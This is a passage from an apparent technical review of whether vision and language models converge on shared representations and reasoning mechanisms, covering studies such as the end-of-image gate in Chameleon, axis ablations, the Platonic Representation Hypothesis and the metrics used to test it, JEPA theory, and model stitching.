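Chameleon can barely write a caption without the end-of-image token. In Emu3, image information doesn't reach the text through this token alone. Blocking it roughly halves the caption scores but harms question answering less than blocking the image tokens does. LLaVA doesn't need the token at all. LLaVA's score of 0.00 on VQAv2, like the zeros in the ablations by Cui and colleagues, may mean that the model stopped giving usable answers.

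Patching gave a similar result. The researchers took the end-of-image vector from a picture of one animal, such as a flamingo, and inserted it into a run with a picture of another, such as an owl. This switched the model's preference to the first animal in about 90% of cases in Chameleon and 75% in Emu3, but had no measurable effect in LLaVA.

Attention weights alone would have suggested the wrong token as the carrier of the image's content. In Chameleon's middle and final layers, the last token of the image received 66–86% of the attention that text gave to the image. But almost none of that token's 30 nearest neighbours among other images showed the same kind of animal, compared with more than 40% of the neighbours of the end-of-image token.

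### What creates the gate

Serra and colleagues suggest three possible causes of the gate: training the model to generate images, training it from scratch, and using an image tokenizer that captures only low-level features. Janus and VILA-U generate images but have no gate, so generating images isn't enough by itself to cause one. But both models differ from Chameleon in the other two respects, so comparing them with it can't fully separate the three causes.

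| Model | Started from a text model | Generates images | Image features learned with captions | Narrow gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chameleon | no | yes | no | yes |
| Emu3 | no | yes | no | partly |
| Janus | yes | yes | yes | no |
| VILA-U | yes | yes | yes | no |
| LLaVA-OneVision | yes | no | yes | no |
| Liquid | yes | yes | no | not studied |

Liquid, in the last row, could help explain Chameleon's narrow gate. It is a language model that its developers later trained on images, using Chameleon's image tokenizer. If Liquid also has a narrow gate, the tokenizer is probably responsible. If it doesn't, Chameleon's training history is the better explanation.

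The gate is also easy to remove. Serra and colleagues fine-tuned Chameleon and Emu3 on 15,000 examples while hiding the end-of-image token from the text. Afterwards, the models did nearly as well without the token as with it. Ordinary fine-tuning left the gate in place. So the weights could already support a more distributed route, or something close to one, even though the original training led the models to rely on the token. A difference in routing between Chameleon and LLaVA is therefore weak evidence of a deep difference in what they can compute.

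### How images change reasoning about text

Models carry over reasoning learned from text to images, but training on images can also influence how they reason about text. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether training on images changes how a model reasons on text-only prompts.

They began by looking for a direction that separates text from images inside the model. If μ_text is the average text vector and μ_visual the average image vector, the vision-language axis is

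v = (μ_text − μ_visual) / ‖μ_text − μ_visual‖

They then gave the model written questions and removed part or all of each hidden state h that lies along this axis:

h_new = h − α(h · v)v

With α = 1, nothing remains along v. If the model doesn't use the axis when it reads text, removing it should make little difference.

The researchers compared spatial tasks, such as deciding whether a list of written directions leads back to the starting point, with symbolic ones, such as evaluating a true/false expression. The table gives some of the results. The changes on the control task for Emu3 and Qwen3-VL are derived from the differences the study reports.

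| Model | Spatial task | Accuracy before and after (%) | Control task | Change in accuracy (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chameleon-7B | following directions | 41.2 → 13.6 | true/false expressions | +5.6 |
| Emu3 | following directions | 41.6 → 0.0 | true/false expressions | −20.8 |
| Liquid | following directions | 54.8 → 42.0 | true/false expressions | +8.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | locating coloured objects | 81.3 → 52.7 | working out who is lying | about +1 |

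In Chameleon, none of 101 random directions had as large a selective effect. Random directions that removed the same amount of the hidden state didn't reproduce the effect either, so the amount removed doesn't fully explain the damage. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model's spatial reasoning about text uses representations that visual training introduced or strengthened.

There are reasons to be cautious about these results. The directions task has yes/no answers, so guessing would get about half of them right. Chameleon was already below that before the ablation, and a fall to 13.6% (or to 0.0% in Emu3) means the model either answered wrongly in a systematic way or stopped giving valid answers. The drops on other spatial tests, and several models' stable scores on a general knowledge test, are evidence against a general breakdown, but they don't rule out a problem with one type of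 answer. This kind of ablation also doesn't consistently harm spatial performance. It barely affected the directions task in Qwen3-VL-8B and raised accuracy by 39 points in the 32-billion-parameter version.

More than one axis separates images from text. In Chameleon-7B, one axis came from the model's embedding table and another from complete prompts with real images. The two were nearly at right angles, yet removing either one hurt performance on the directions task. In the 30-billion-parameter Chameleon, removing the first type of axis had no selective effect in any of 19 settings, while removing the second had a large one. It is safer to say that several axes that separate images from text also matter for this task.

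### Whether visual training put it there

To find out where the effect came from, Zhang and colleagues moved the axes into text-only models. Chameleon's axis lowered LLaMA-7B's accuracy on the directions task by only 2 points, which they take as evidence that visual training introduced the effect.

Testing Chameleon's axis in LLaMA-7B doesn't work as a control if Chameleon was trained from scratch. The two models would then have similar architectures, but Chameleon wouldn't have started from LLaMA-7B's weights, so its axis would be little better than a random direction in LLaMA-7B. LLaMA-7B might have an equivalent axis in a different direction.

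The Qwen comparison is much more informative because the models are related. An axis from Qwen2.5-VL had a selective effect (the fall on the spatial task minus the fall on the control) of 18.5 points in the text-only Qwen2.5-7B. So part of what seems to come from visual training was already in the text model. In the next generation, the effect was about 34 points in the text-only Qwen3-8B and 30 in Qwen3-VL-8B. The text-only model also lost about 5 points on every task, whereas the controls in Qwen3-VL were unaffected. Visual training therefore appears to reshape the backbone by making the axis's role more specific, although the axis matters about as much as before. Qwen3's developers haven't fully published its training data, so Qwen3-8B's status as a text-only model is less certain.

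A finished model can use similar components for images and text because its image processing adapted to components inherited from a language model, because those components changed to suit images, or for both reasons.

Zhang and colleagues also studied two unified models, BAGEL and Janus-Pro, which both understand and generate images. Each has one visual pathway for understanding and another for generation, and both feed the language backbone. They calculated a separate axis for each pathway. In BAGEL, removing the generation axis had a selective effect of 16.8 points on spatial tasks. Removing the understanding axis had no significant selective effect, even though a simple classifier could use it to tell spatial from symbolic problems with about 73% accuracy. Removing 16 directions from the understanding pathway together lowered performance more on the controls (−32.3 points) than on the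 spatial tasks (−19.7).

They infer that learning to generate images compresses spatial information into a form that text reasoning can use. That may be right, but the generation axis in BAGEL is not purely spatial, since removing it also cut accuracy on GSM8K mathematics problems by 53.6 points. The two pathways also use different image encoders, so a proper test of the explanation would need models that differ only in whether they learn to generate images.

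### Giving each modality its own weights

Joint training doesn't have to use one set of weights. *Mixture-of-Transformers* (2024) presents a design in which text tokens and image tokens have their own feed-forward layers, normalisation and attention matrices. For a token i of modality m (text or image), the query, key and value are

qᵢ = W_Q(m) xᵢ,  kᵢ = W_K(m) xᵢ,  vᵢ = W_V(m) xᵢ

Attention still runs over the whole sequence, so a word can use information from any part of the picture, but separate matrices process the words and the picture.

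If a model has separate weights for images and text, similar mechanisms in both sets would be stronger evidence that it reasons the same way across the two than overlap in a shared set would be. A neuron in the image weights can't respond to a written list, so the model can't save capacity by using that neuron for both images and text. If both sets developed a similar way of counting, the model would have had to learn it twice.

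| Setup | Can weights come from a text-only model? | Do the same weights process images and text? | Can errors on text shape the image processing? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text backbone with a projector | yes | yes | yes |
| Joint training, shared weights | no | yes | yes |
| Joint training, separate weights | no | no | yes, through attention |
| Separate training | no | no | no |

Similarity between the image and text weights in the third row still doesn't establish that they converged independently. When the model gets a word in a caption wrong, the error signal travels back through attention to the image weights, and training adjusts them to produce whatever the text weights can use. If developers create the image weights by copying trained text weights, any similarity could also be inherited from the copy.

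Researchers would also need to change how they measure similarity. In a fully separated design, the image weights and the text weights can use different coordinates, as two separately trained models can, because rotating every image vector and adjusting only the image weights to match would leave the output unchanged. A model with shared weights doesn't have this freedom, because adjusting its matrices for rotated image vectors would also change how they process text. The separate image and text weights could therefore carry out identical steps while their hidden states had a cosine similarity near 0. Neuron numbers wouldn't match either. A fair comparison would have to test whether the two sets of weights perform the same functions, for example whether both contain features that track how many trees the model has found so far.

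Nikankin and colleagues' circuit comparison could help here, but only the part covering the list and the picture would be informative, because the text weights would process the question and answer in both versions.

Their experiments don't answer the question, because all three of their models use a single decoder for both inputs. The same is true of the models in *The Narrow Gate*. *Mixture-of-Transformers* trains models with separate weights in the same setting as Chameleon and tests separating different components of the transformer. Those experiments can show whether separate weights help a model learn, but not whether the two sets end up doing the same thing, because a model could learn faster in either case.

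## Models trained separately on images and on text

The direct test of convergence is to compare an image model and a text model that were trained entirely separately. If both use the same mechanism, neither a shared base model nor a shared training run can explain the similarity.

Most comparisons of separately trained models test whether two models represent the same items as similar. Far fewer examine how the models reason.

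### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is that neural networks' representations converge as the networks grow, even if they are trained on different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of objects. A photograph of a dog and a sentence about the dog would be two shadows of the same thing, and a network trained on either images or text could recover the structure behind both.

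Their main measure was mutual nearest-neighbour agreement. A researcher takes n images with captions, and gives the images to a vision model and the captions to a language model. For each item i, let V(i) be the k other items whose images the vision model places closest to image i. Let T(i) be the k other items whose captions the language model places closest to caption i. The score for the item is

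sᵢ = |V(i) ∩ T(i)| / k

and the agreement between the models is the average over all items. The models can have vectors of different sizes and in different coordinates, because each finds neighbours in its own space.

Here is an invented example with five items and k = 2:

| Item | Nearest in the vision model | Nearest in the language model | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Husky | wolf, poodle | poodle, cat | 0.5 |
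| Wolf | husky, poodle | husky, cat | 0.5 |
| Poodle | husky, cat | husky, cat | 1 |
| Cat | poodle, husky | poodle, husky | 1 |
| Car | wolf, cat | poodle, husky | 0 |

The average is 0.6, only 0.1 above the k/(n − 1), or 0.5, that two unrelated models would score on average. The car also shows a weakness of small collections. Nothing else in the set resembles a car, so both models have to pick animals.

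Huh and colleagues used 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia with k = 10, which gives a chance level of about 0.01. They found that more capable language models aligned more closely with vision models such as DINOv2, which was trained without captions.

### Agreement in larger collections

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the same 1,024 items as queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. They mainly compared DINOv2 with OpenLLaMA, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters.

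| Neighbours compared | Agreement with 1,024 items | Agreement with 15 million items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |

Pairs of models with the same kind of input held up much better as the collections grew, with scores between 0.35 and 0.62.

In a large collection, both models can find very close neighbours, but these may not match, because there is more than one reasonable way to measure similarity. For a captioned photograph of a car, the vision model's nearest neighbour might be another car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car in any pose.

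Keeping k at 10 makes the test stricter as the collection grows. The ten nearest neighbours make up about 1% of a collection of 1,024 items, but less than a millionth of a collection of 15 million. A score of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the chance level. When Koepke and colleagues instead kept k at 1% of the collection, agreement was stable. So the two models share something, but it seems to be broad categories rather than fine distinctions.

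The comparison with same-modality pairs is imperfect because those pairs differ from the image-text pairs in more than modality. One was OpenLLaMA and a larger model from the same family. Another was DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder, whose representations can match on details that captions leave out, such as the pose of a car. Some of the gap between images and text must therefore come from information missing from the captions.

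Koepke and colleagues had a model write captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs. Longer captions raised the agreement between image models and text models, but the gains stopped at around 100 to 250 words. They measured agreement with representational similarity analysis (RSA), the rank correlation between two models' distances for every pair of items. Vision models from different families had a correlation of about 0.82, and pairs of an image model and a text model reached only 51–58% of that level. On centred kernel alignment (CKA), which depends mostly on the largest directions of variation, these pairs reached 83–92% of the level between vision models.

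One result doesn't fit this account so well. Within single ImageNet categories, where only fine distinctions remain, the image–text correlation reached 77–85% of the correlation between vision models, a higher proportion than for the whole collection. This could partly be because vision models agree less with each other within a category, which would lower the level used for comparison. Still, image and text models seem to agree on a good deal of fine structure too when the captions are detailed.

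### Correcting for width and depth

Similarity scores can also rise with model size when there is no real similarity. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić identify two causes.

The first is width. CKA and related measures depend on how two sets of vectors vary together across n items. For independent vectors with x and y dimensions, each with variance 1, the expected squared size of the matrix of covariances between them is

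xy / (n − 1)

so wider models produce more similarity by chance. Mutual nearest-neighbour agreement doesn't have this problem, since its chance level depends only on k and n.

The second cause is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, and two with 32 layers each give 1,024. The best of 1,024 chance scores tends to be higher than the best of 144.

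Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the captions, so that images no longer go with their own captions, and repeating the whole calculation, including the choice of layers. Many shuffles give a threshold t that chance scores exceed only about 5% of the time. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

(s − t) / (1 − t)

or 0 if the original score s is below the threshold. Suppose a pair of wide models scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.25, and a narrower pair scores 0.20 with a threshold of 0.05. Their calibrated scores are about 0.07 and 0.16, so the order reverses.

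Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the 1,024 Wikipedia items. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45. Other global measures also lost their upward trend, but mutual nearest-neighbour agreement kept a correlation of about 0.85. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

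Koepke and colleagues instead interpret the surviving agreement as overlap in broad categories. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1% of the collection, the range where they found only coarse agreement. On this view, the local similarity that survives calibration and the global similarity that mostly disappears both measure this overlap. That description seems right, since a neighbourhood containing 1% of a small, varied collection isn't very local, but the agreement is still real.

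You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, object to the contrast between local and global. Nearest-neighbour agreement compares which items are related, while CKA compares numerical similarities, so the two measures differ in more than scale. They built a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, they found the minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that connects all the items with the smallest total length. They then counted the links that two models' trees have in common:

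overlap = |links in both trees| / (n − 1)

All 204 pairs overlapped significantly more than chance would predict, and the overlap generally increased with model size. You et al. conclude that models agree on global relations as well as local ones.

However, much of the tree reflects local structure. If no two distances are equal, a minimum spanning tree contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half the tree. It is therefore unsurprising that the tree overlap and the nearest-neighbour score had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the pairs. The study also used the same 1,024 items, so the objection about coarse structure applies to it too.

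Their results on distances are clearer. They gave each shared link a weight that falls as the two models disagree about its length:

weight = exp(−|log(length in A / length in B)| / τ)

Lengths are relative to the typical large distances in each model, and a smaller τ makes the test stricter.

| τ | Share of the neighbour agreement that remains | Share of the tree agreement that remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
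| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

At τ = 0.01, a 5% difference in length cuts a link's weight to less than 0.01. Two vision models might also score poorly on this test, so a same-modality baseline would help. It is more telling that larger models no longer agree much more than smaller ones once distances have to match closely. If they were converging on one representation, their distances should have converged too.

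### Better captions and better language models

A central prediction of the hypothesis is that agreement will keep rising as models improve. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models on the Wikipedia items and measured their capability with tests of knowledge and reasoning. By these measures, recent models did not continue the earlier trend.

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, suggest that the problem was the Wikipedia captions, which are short and often describe something other than the picture. With DOCCI, a dataset of long, careful descriptions written by people, agreement with the vision model DINOv3 had a correlation of 0.66 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, across 21 language models. The correlation was still 0.59 when they shortened the descriptions to about a tenth of their length, so length was not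 the only reason.

Image and text models trained separately also showed fairly high agreement. On both DOCCI and COCO, DINOv2 and DINOv3 scored above 0.3 with text-embedding models, which is higher than the agreement between CLIP's own image and text encoders, which were trained together. Pairs of models that take the same kind of input scored around 0.5. All of these comparisons used 10 neighbours out of 1,024 items.

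Herbst and colleagues found that language models with higher scores on ARC, a set of science questions, agreed more with vision models (a correlation of 0.73). Agreement had no significant correlation with scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and this is the most relevant result for claims about reasoning. They suggest that vision and language models share semantic knowledge about the world, which matters less for mathematics. Language models can apparently get better at multi-step calculation without representing photo captions any more like a vision model represents the photos.

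### A proof, and what it assumes

The dispute so far is about measurements, but Balestriero and LeCun (2026) ask in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* when separate training must lead to the same representation. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns by giving related inputs similar vectors, and an extra term in the loss stops it from giving every input the same vector. The related inputs, called a positive pair, might be two crops of one photograph or two captions for one scene.

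The proof is short. Let z be a state of the world, g(z) the photograph or text that shows it, and f the encoder. Write h(z) = f(g(z)) for the vector that the encoder ends up giving to that state. The loss depends only on these vectors and on which states form positive pairs. If the image model and the text model pair the same states, they are minimising the same function of h. Suppose the best solution h* is unique apart from rotations. Then there are rotations Q₁ and Q₂ such that

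image vector for z = Q₁h*(z)

text vector for z = Q₂h*(z)

and a single rotation turns one model's vectors into the other's, although neither model has processed the other kind of data.

The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. It assumes that each photograph or text completely determines the state of the world, but a real caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows. It also assumes that both models reach the best possible solution. Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that none of their experiments meets all the conditions exactly.

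The theory still makes a useful prediction. Two different captions for one scene have little in common except the scene, so a model trained to match them should ignore wording. A model that predicts the next word gets both parts of its training example from one document, so it also has to learn about style and phrasing. It should therefore agree less with vision. Balestriero and LeCun tested this with text encoders of 109 million parameters, trained on texts that belong to 940 million web images:

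| Text model | Agreement with DINOv2 (1,024 Wikipedia items, k = 10) |
| --- | --- |
| JEPA trained to match texts about the same image | 0.184 |
| Same-sized model trained to predict the next word of the same texts | 0.111 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.154 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.151 |
| CLIP's text encoder | 0.124 |

The JEPA reached the same agreement as next-word prediction with 42 times fewer training samples. Its lead over Qwen2.5-72B also held on 5,000 COCO items (0.161 against 0.108), where ten neighbours are a smaller share of the collection. One training run with a different setting reached only 0.121, which would put it below both large language models.

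But this text model still received information about images through its training data, although no weights passed between the two models. An image captioner with a CLIP vision encoder wrote two of the three texts for each image. In a smaller experiment without these generated captions, agreement fell from 0.107 to 0.060. Even when people write the captions, the model learns from its training data which sentences describe the same photograph. The result is good evidence that the choice of training pairs affects alignment, and weaker evidence that text alone leads to the structure that vision models learn.

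### Why similar representations can hide different reasoning

Suppose two models add pairs of numbers, one by adding digit by digit and carrying, the other by using a memorised table of answers. Both place problems with similar digits close together in their early layers, and problems with the same answer close together in their late layers. Their mutual nearest-neighbour agreement could be perfect in both the early and late layers, even though they reach the answer by different steps. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to test problems outside the table, or change the carried digit inside the first model and see whether the answer changes with it.

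Something similar may happen between language models. *Convergence Without Understanding* reports that their representations are most similar in the layers before the answer forms, and on hard problems where their reasoning fails. It explains this by proposing that the models converge on how they represent the input but not on how they process it.

Comparisons of separately trained image and text models are also limited because they test the models on photographs and captions rather than reasoning problems. Finding that two models both place a beach scene near other beach scenes shows little about how either would count the umbrellas. The usual procedure also averages a language model's vectors over all the words in a caption, which can obscure the information about individual objects that a counting mechanism would need.

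Low agreement doesn't rule out shared reasoning either. Two models could count in exactly the same way and still score poorly, because the counting mechanism might use only a few of a model's thousands of dimensions, while the subject of the photograph determines most of the nearest neighbours.

### What model stitching can show

Model stitching comes closer to testing function. Researchers use a small trained map to join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, then check whether the combined network still works. The matrix that connected BEiT to GPT-J is an example of such a map.

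A hybrid can work even if the two networks represent different things. For example, if every 3 in a set of handwritten digits is red, every 4 is blue, and so on, one network could learn to recognise the shapes while another learns only the colours. A map that turns "red" into "shaped like a 3" would let the shape network's later layers identify the digits perfectly from the output of the colour network's early layers. The hybrid would fail only on digits in unexpected colours. Smith and colleagues studied this kind of problem in 2025, and Koepke and colleagues cite their work as evidence that networks can be functionally compatible even when their internal representations don't match.

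Restricting the map makes the test more informative. A rotation can align one space with another but can't rearrange the items within it. Balestriero and LeCun trained a decoder to turn text vectors back into sentences, then used a rotation-like map to convert DINOv2's image vectors into inputs for it. They fitted the map on photographs and captions from Flickr30k and tested it there and on COCO. The table gives the CIDEr scores of the resulting captions (higher is better).

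| Map from image vectors to text vectors | New Flickr30k images | COCO images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rotation | 0.504 | 0.802 |
| Any linear map | 0.531 | 0.635 |
| Two-layer network | 0.498 | 0.585 |

An unrestricted linear map did slightly better than the rotation on Flickr30k, the dataset it was fitted to, but the rotation did much better on the other dataset. One would expect this if the two spaces had a similar shape and the more flexible maps had partly learned the peculiarities of Flickr30k.

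A captioner like this provides little evidence about reasoning, because the image model supplies the content and the text model writes the sentence. To test a reasoning step, researchers would have to take the image model's internal state after it has completed that step. For example, they could take the state of a vision model that has already counted the objects in a picture, and map it into a text model at the point where that model has counted the words in a list. If a map fitted on counts from one to five also worked for six to nine, the two models would probably represent number in a similar way, though they might still have arrived at the number differently.

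### Mechanisms in models that learned from images

A comparison of mechanisms needs vision models that do something like reasoning, and whose mechanisms researchers have identified. Two studies from 2024 provide candidates.

In *Finding Visual Task Vectors*, Hojel, Bai and colleagues looked for the visual counterpart of the task vectors in language models. They studied MAE-VQGAN, a model that fills in missing parts of images. A user gives it a grid with an example input, an example output and a new input, and leaves the last square blank. If the example shows a photograph and its segmentation, the model tries to fill the blank with a segmentation of the new photograph.

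They averaged the model's internal activations over many prompts for each task, then used a search algorithm to choose which averages to insert. With the chosen averages inserted, the model could do the task without any examples. So a model with no language backbone can also represent a task in its activations, separately from the images in the prompt.

The resemblance to text models is loose. Luo and colleagues inserted a single vector at the end of a prompt, while the visual method inserts a selected set of activations. The tasks also differ, since segmenting a photograph has no obvious equivalent among text tasks such as naming a country's capital. Any model that can follow examples has to store what the examples have in common, so finding task information in both kinds of model is only weak evidence that they use the same mechanism. A stronger comparison would use a rule that works in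 both images and text, such as reversing the order of a row of items.

Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues, in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, studied a task closer to abstract reasoning. They fine-tuned pretrained vision transformers to judge whether two objects in an image are the same or different. In a harder version, the image shows two pairs of objects, and the model judges whether both pairs have the same relation.

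The models often worked in two stages. They first extracted each object's features, such as shape and colour, and stored them in separable form, then compared the objects. The researchers could change a model's judgement by intervening on the stored features, which is causal evidence that the comparison uses them. A failure at either stage could prevent a model from learning a solution that generalises.

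The pretrained models included CLIP, which learned from captions, and DINOv2, which did not. The fine-tuning used only the labels for same and different. A transformer can therefore learn to compare objects without training on language.

A text model asked whether two written words are the same might also identify each word before comparing them. That would be some evidence that the two models reason similarly, but the task partly requires this order, because a model can hardly compare features it has not yet extracted. It would be more informative to test whether both models store shape and colour (or their verbal equivalents) separately, and whether both represent "same" in a form that later layers can use for any kind of object.

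Neither study compares its vision models' circuits with those of a text model. For counting, such a comparison might go as follows:

1. Train or choose a vision model that counts objects in pictures and a text-only model that counts words in lists, with no common weights.
2. Look in each model for an internal variable, such as a running total.
3. Replace the running total for one input with that for another, and check whether the answer changes by the expected amount.
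4. Repeat the test on a second vision model and a second text model, to learn how much models of the same kind agree.

If the two kinds of model converge on the same mechanism, the running total should appear in both and play the same role. If the text model kept a running total while the vision model estimated the number in one step, their mechanisms would differ even if both models always gave the right answer.

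### Steering a vision model with directions from a text model

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, come closer to this than the neighbour comparisons do, because they study how internal states affect the output. They used the Jacobian lens on both kinds of model. For a given layer, let J be the average effect of small changes in the hidden state on the model's final state, and let u be the output vector for the word "elephant". Then

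v = Jᵀu

is the direction in that layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce "elephant". An image classifier has a similar direction for each of its categories.

Researchers took 19 vision transformers trained only to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories, and 23 language models. For each pair of a vision model and a language model, they fitted a rotation between the two models' sets of directions using just under 600 category names, then tested it on 120 others. They left close relatives of the test categories out of the fitting, so the rotation could not simply rely on a similar animal.

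Adding a rotated language-model direction to a classifier's image patches raised the target category's score in all 437 pairs. Transfer from the classifier to the language model also worked. The table gives the average increase in the target's score relative to the alternatives, in logits.

| Direction of transfer | Rotated direction from the other model | The model's own direction | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
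| Language model to image classifier | 3.10 | 13.5 | 23% |
| Image classifier to language model | 3.11 | 15.7 | 20% |

When the researchers fitted the rotation to shuffled names, the effect was close to zero. The models shared no weights, and the classifiers had never processed a sentence, so a shared language backbone can't explain the transfer.

The shared structure is fairly coarse, as in the work on neighbours. About two thirds of the increase also went to related categories. The intended category came out ahead of all its close relatives 47% of the time, compared with 29% expected by chance.

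These classifiers may also not be entirely free from language, because ImageNet's categories are English nouns from WordNet. The classifiers never received the names, but they were trained to make the same distinctions as the nouns. When Murphy and Brostow tested DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learned without labels, the agreement in these directions was lower than for networks with random weights in their main layers (0.140 against 0.174), and it fell as the models grew. The DINO models needed an added classifier to produce category scores.

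Murphy and Brostow infer that this kind of alignment requires a model trained end to end to produce meaningful outputs. Alternatively, the labels themselves may have brought in the structure of language. Training a classifier on categories that don't correspond to nouns, such as groups of images with similar DINOv2 representations, could separate the two explanations. If that classifier's directions also matched a language model's, the category names would not be the cause.

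*The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that as models become more powerful, their representations approach the structure of language, whatever data they learned from. The results for DINOv2 and DINOv3 don't support extending this idea to how representations affect outputs, since larger models matched language less.

Even a perfect match between these directions would not show that the models use the same reasoning steps, because the Jacobian lens combines the effects of all the later layers. Two sets of layers could turn the same change into the same answer through different intermediate steps.

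### What separately trained models still share

Most of the models in these comparisons are transformers, and architecture alone can produce similarity, as it did among the randomly initialised language models in *Convergence Without Understanding*. But those networks all received the same text, and an untrained network preserves some of the structure of its input. An image and its caption don't share that kind of structure. When Balestriero and LeCun compared images and captions using an untrained text encoder, nearest-neighbour agreement was 0.010, exactly the chance level. Architecture alone therefore doesn't explain the neighbour agreement between trained image and text models. It could still make particular mechanisms, such as attention heads that compare two items, more likely to develop during training.

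The training data is a more serious problem. People choose what to photograph and what to write about, and they tend to choose the same things. Koepke and colleagues consider agreement on broad categories to be what one would expect from overlapping internet data. Language and vision can also influence each other's training more directly:

| Model | What it learned from | How the other modality could have had an influence |
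| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenLLaMA | text | people's written descriptions of what they see |
| JEPA text encoder | texts grouped by image | the grouping, and captions generated from images |
| DINOv2 | images without captions or labels | people's choice of which images to take and collect |
| MAE-VQGAN | images, including figures from research papers | words printed in the figures |
| ImageNet classifiers | images sorted into categories | categories based on English nouns |
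| CLIP's image encoder | images with captions | the captions |

Finally, the tests rely on images and text that people or models have paired. A caption usually describes the things in a photograph that are easy to put into words, so the test items favour content that images and text share. The score is also designed for one caption per image. When Koepke and colleagues used several captions for each image, or several images for each caption, agreement fell. They treat this as a limitation of the measure, because the models had not changed.

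In a newer method, Schnaus and colleagues align the two models without paired images and captions. They match the overall shapes of the two sets of vectors, using images from one half of COCO and captions from the other. Balestriero and LeCun reran the method with DINOv2 and Qwen3-8B. They used the resulting map to sort CIFAR-10's small photographs into its ten named classes with 83.4% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. On 100 ImageNet classes, the right name was among the top five only 47.6% of the time. The two models must arrange broad categories quite similarly for this to work at all. But both halves of COCO come from one collection of everyday scenes. A harder test would use photographs and writing collected separately for different purposes.
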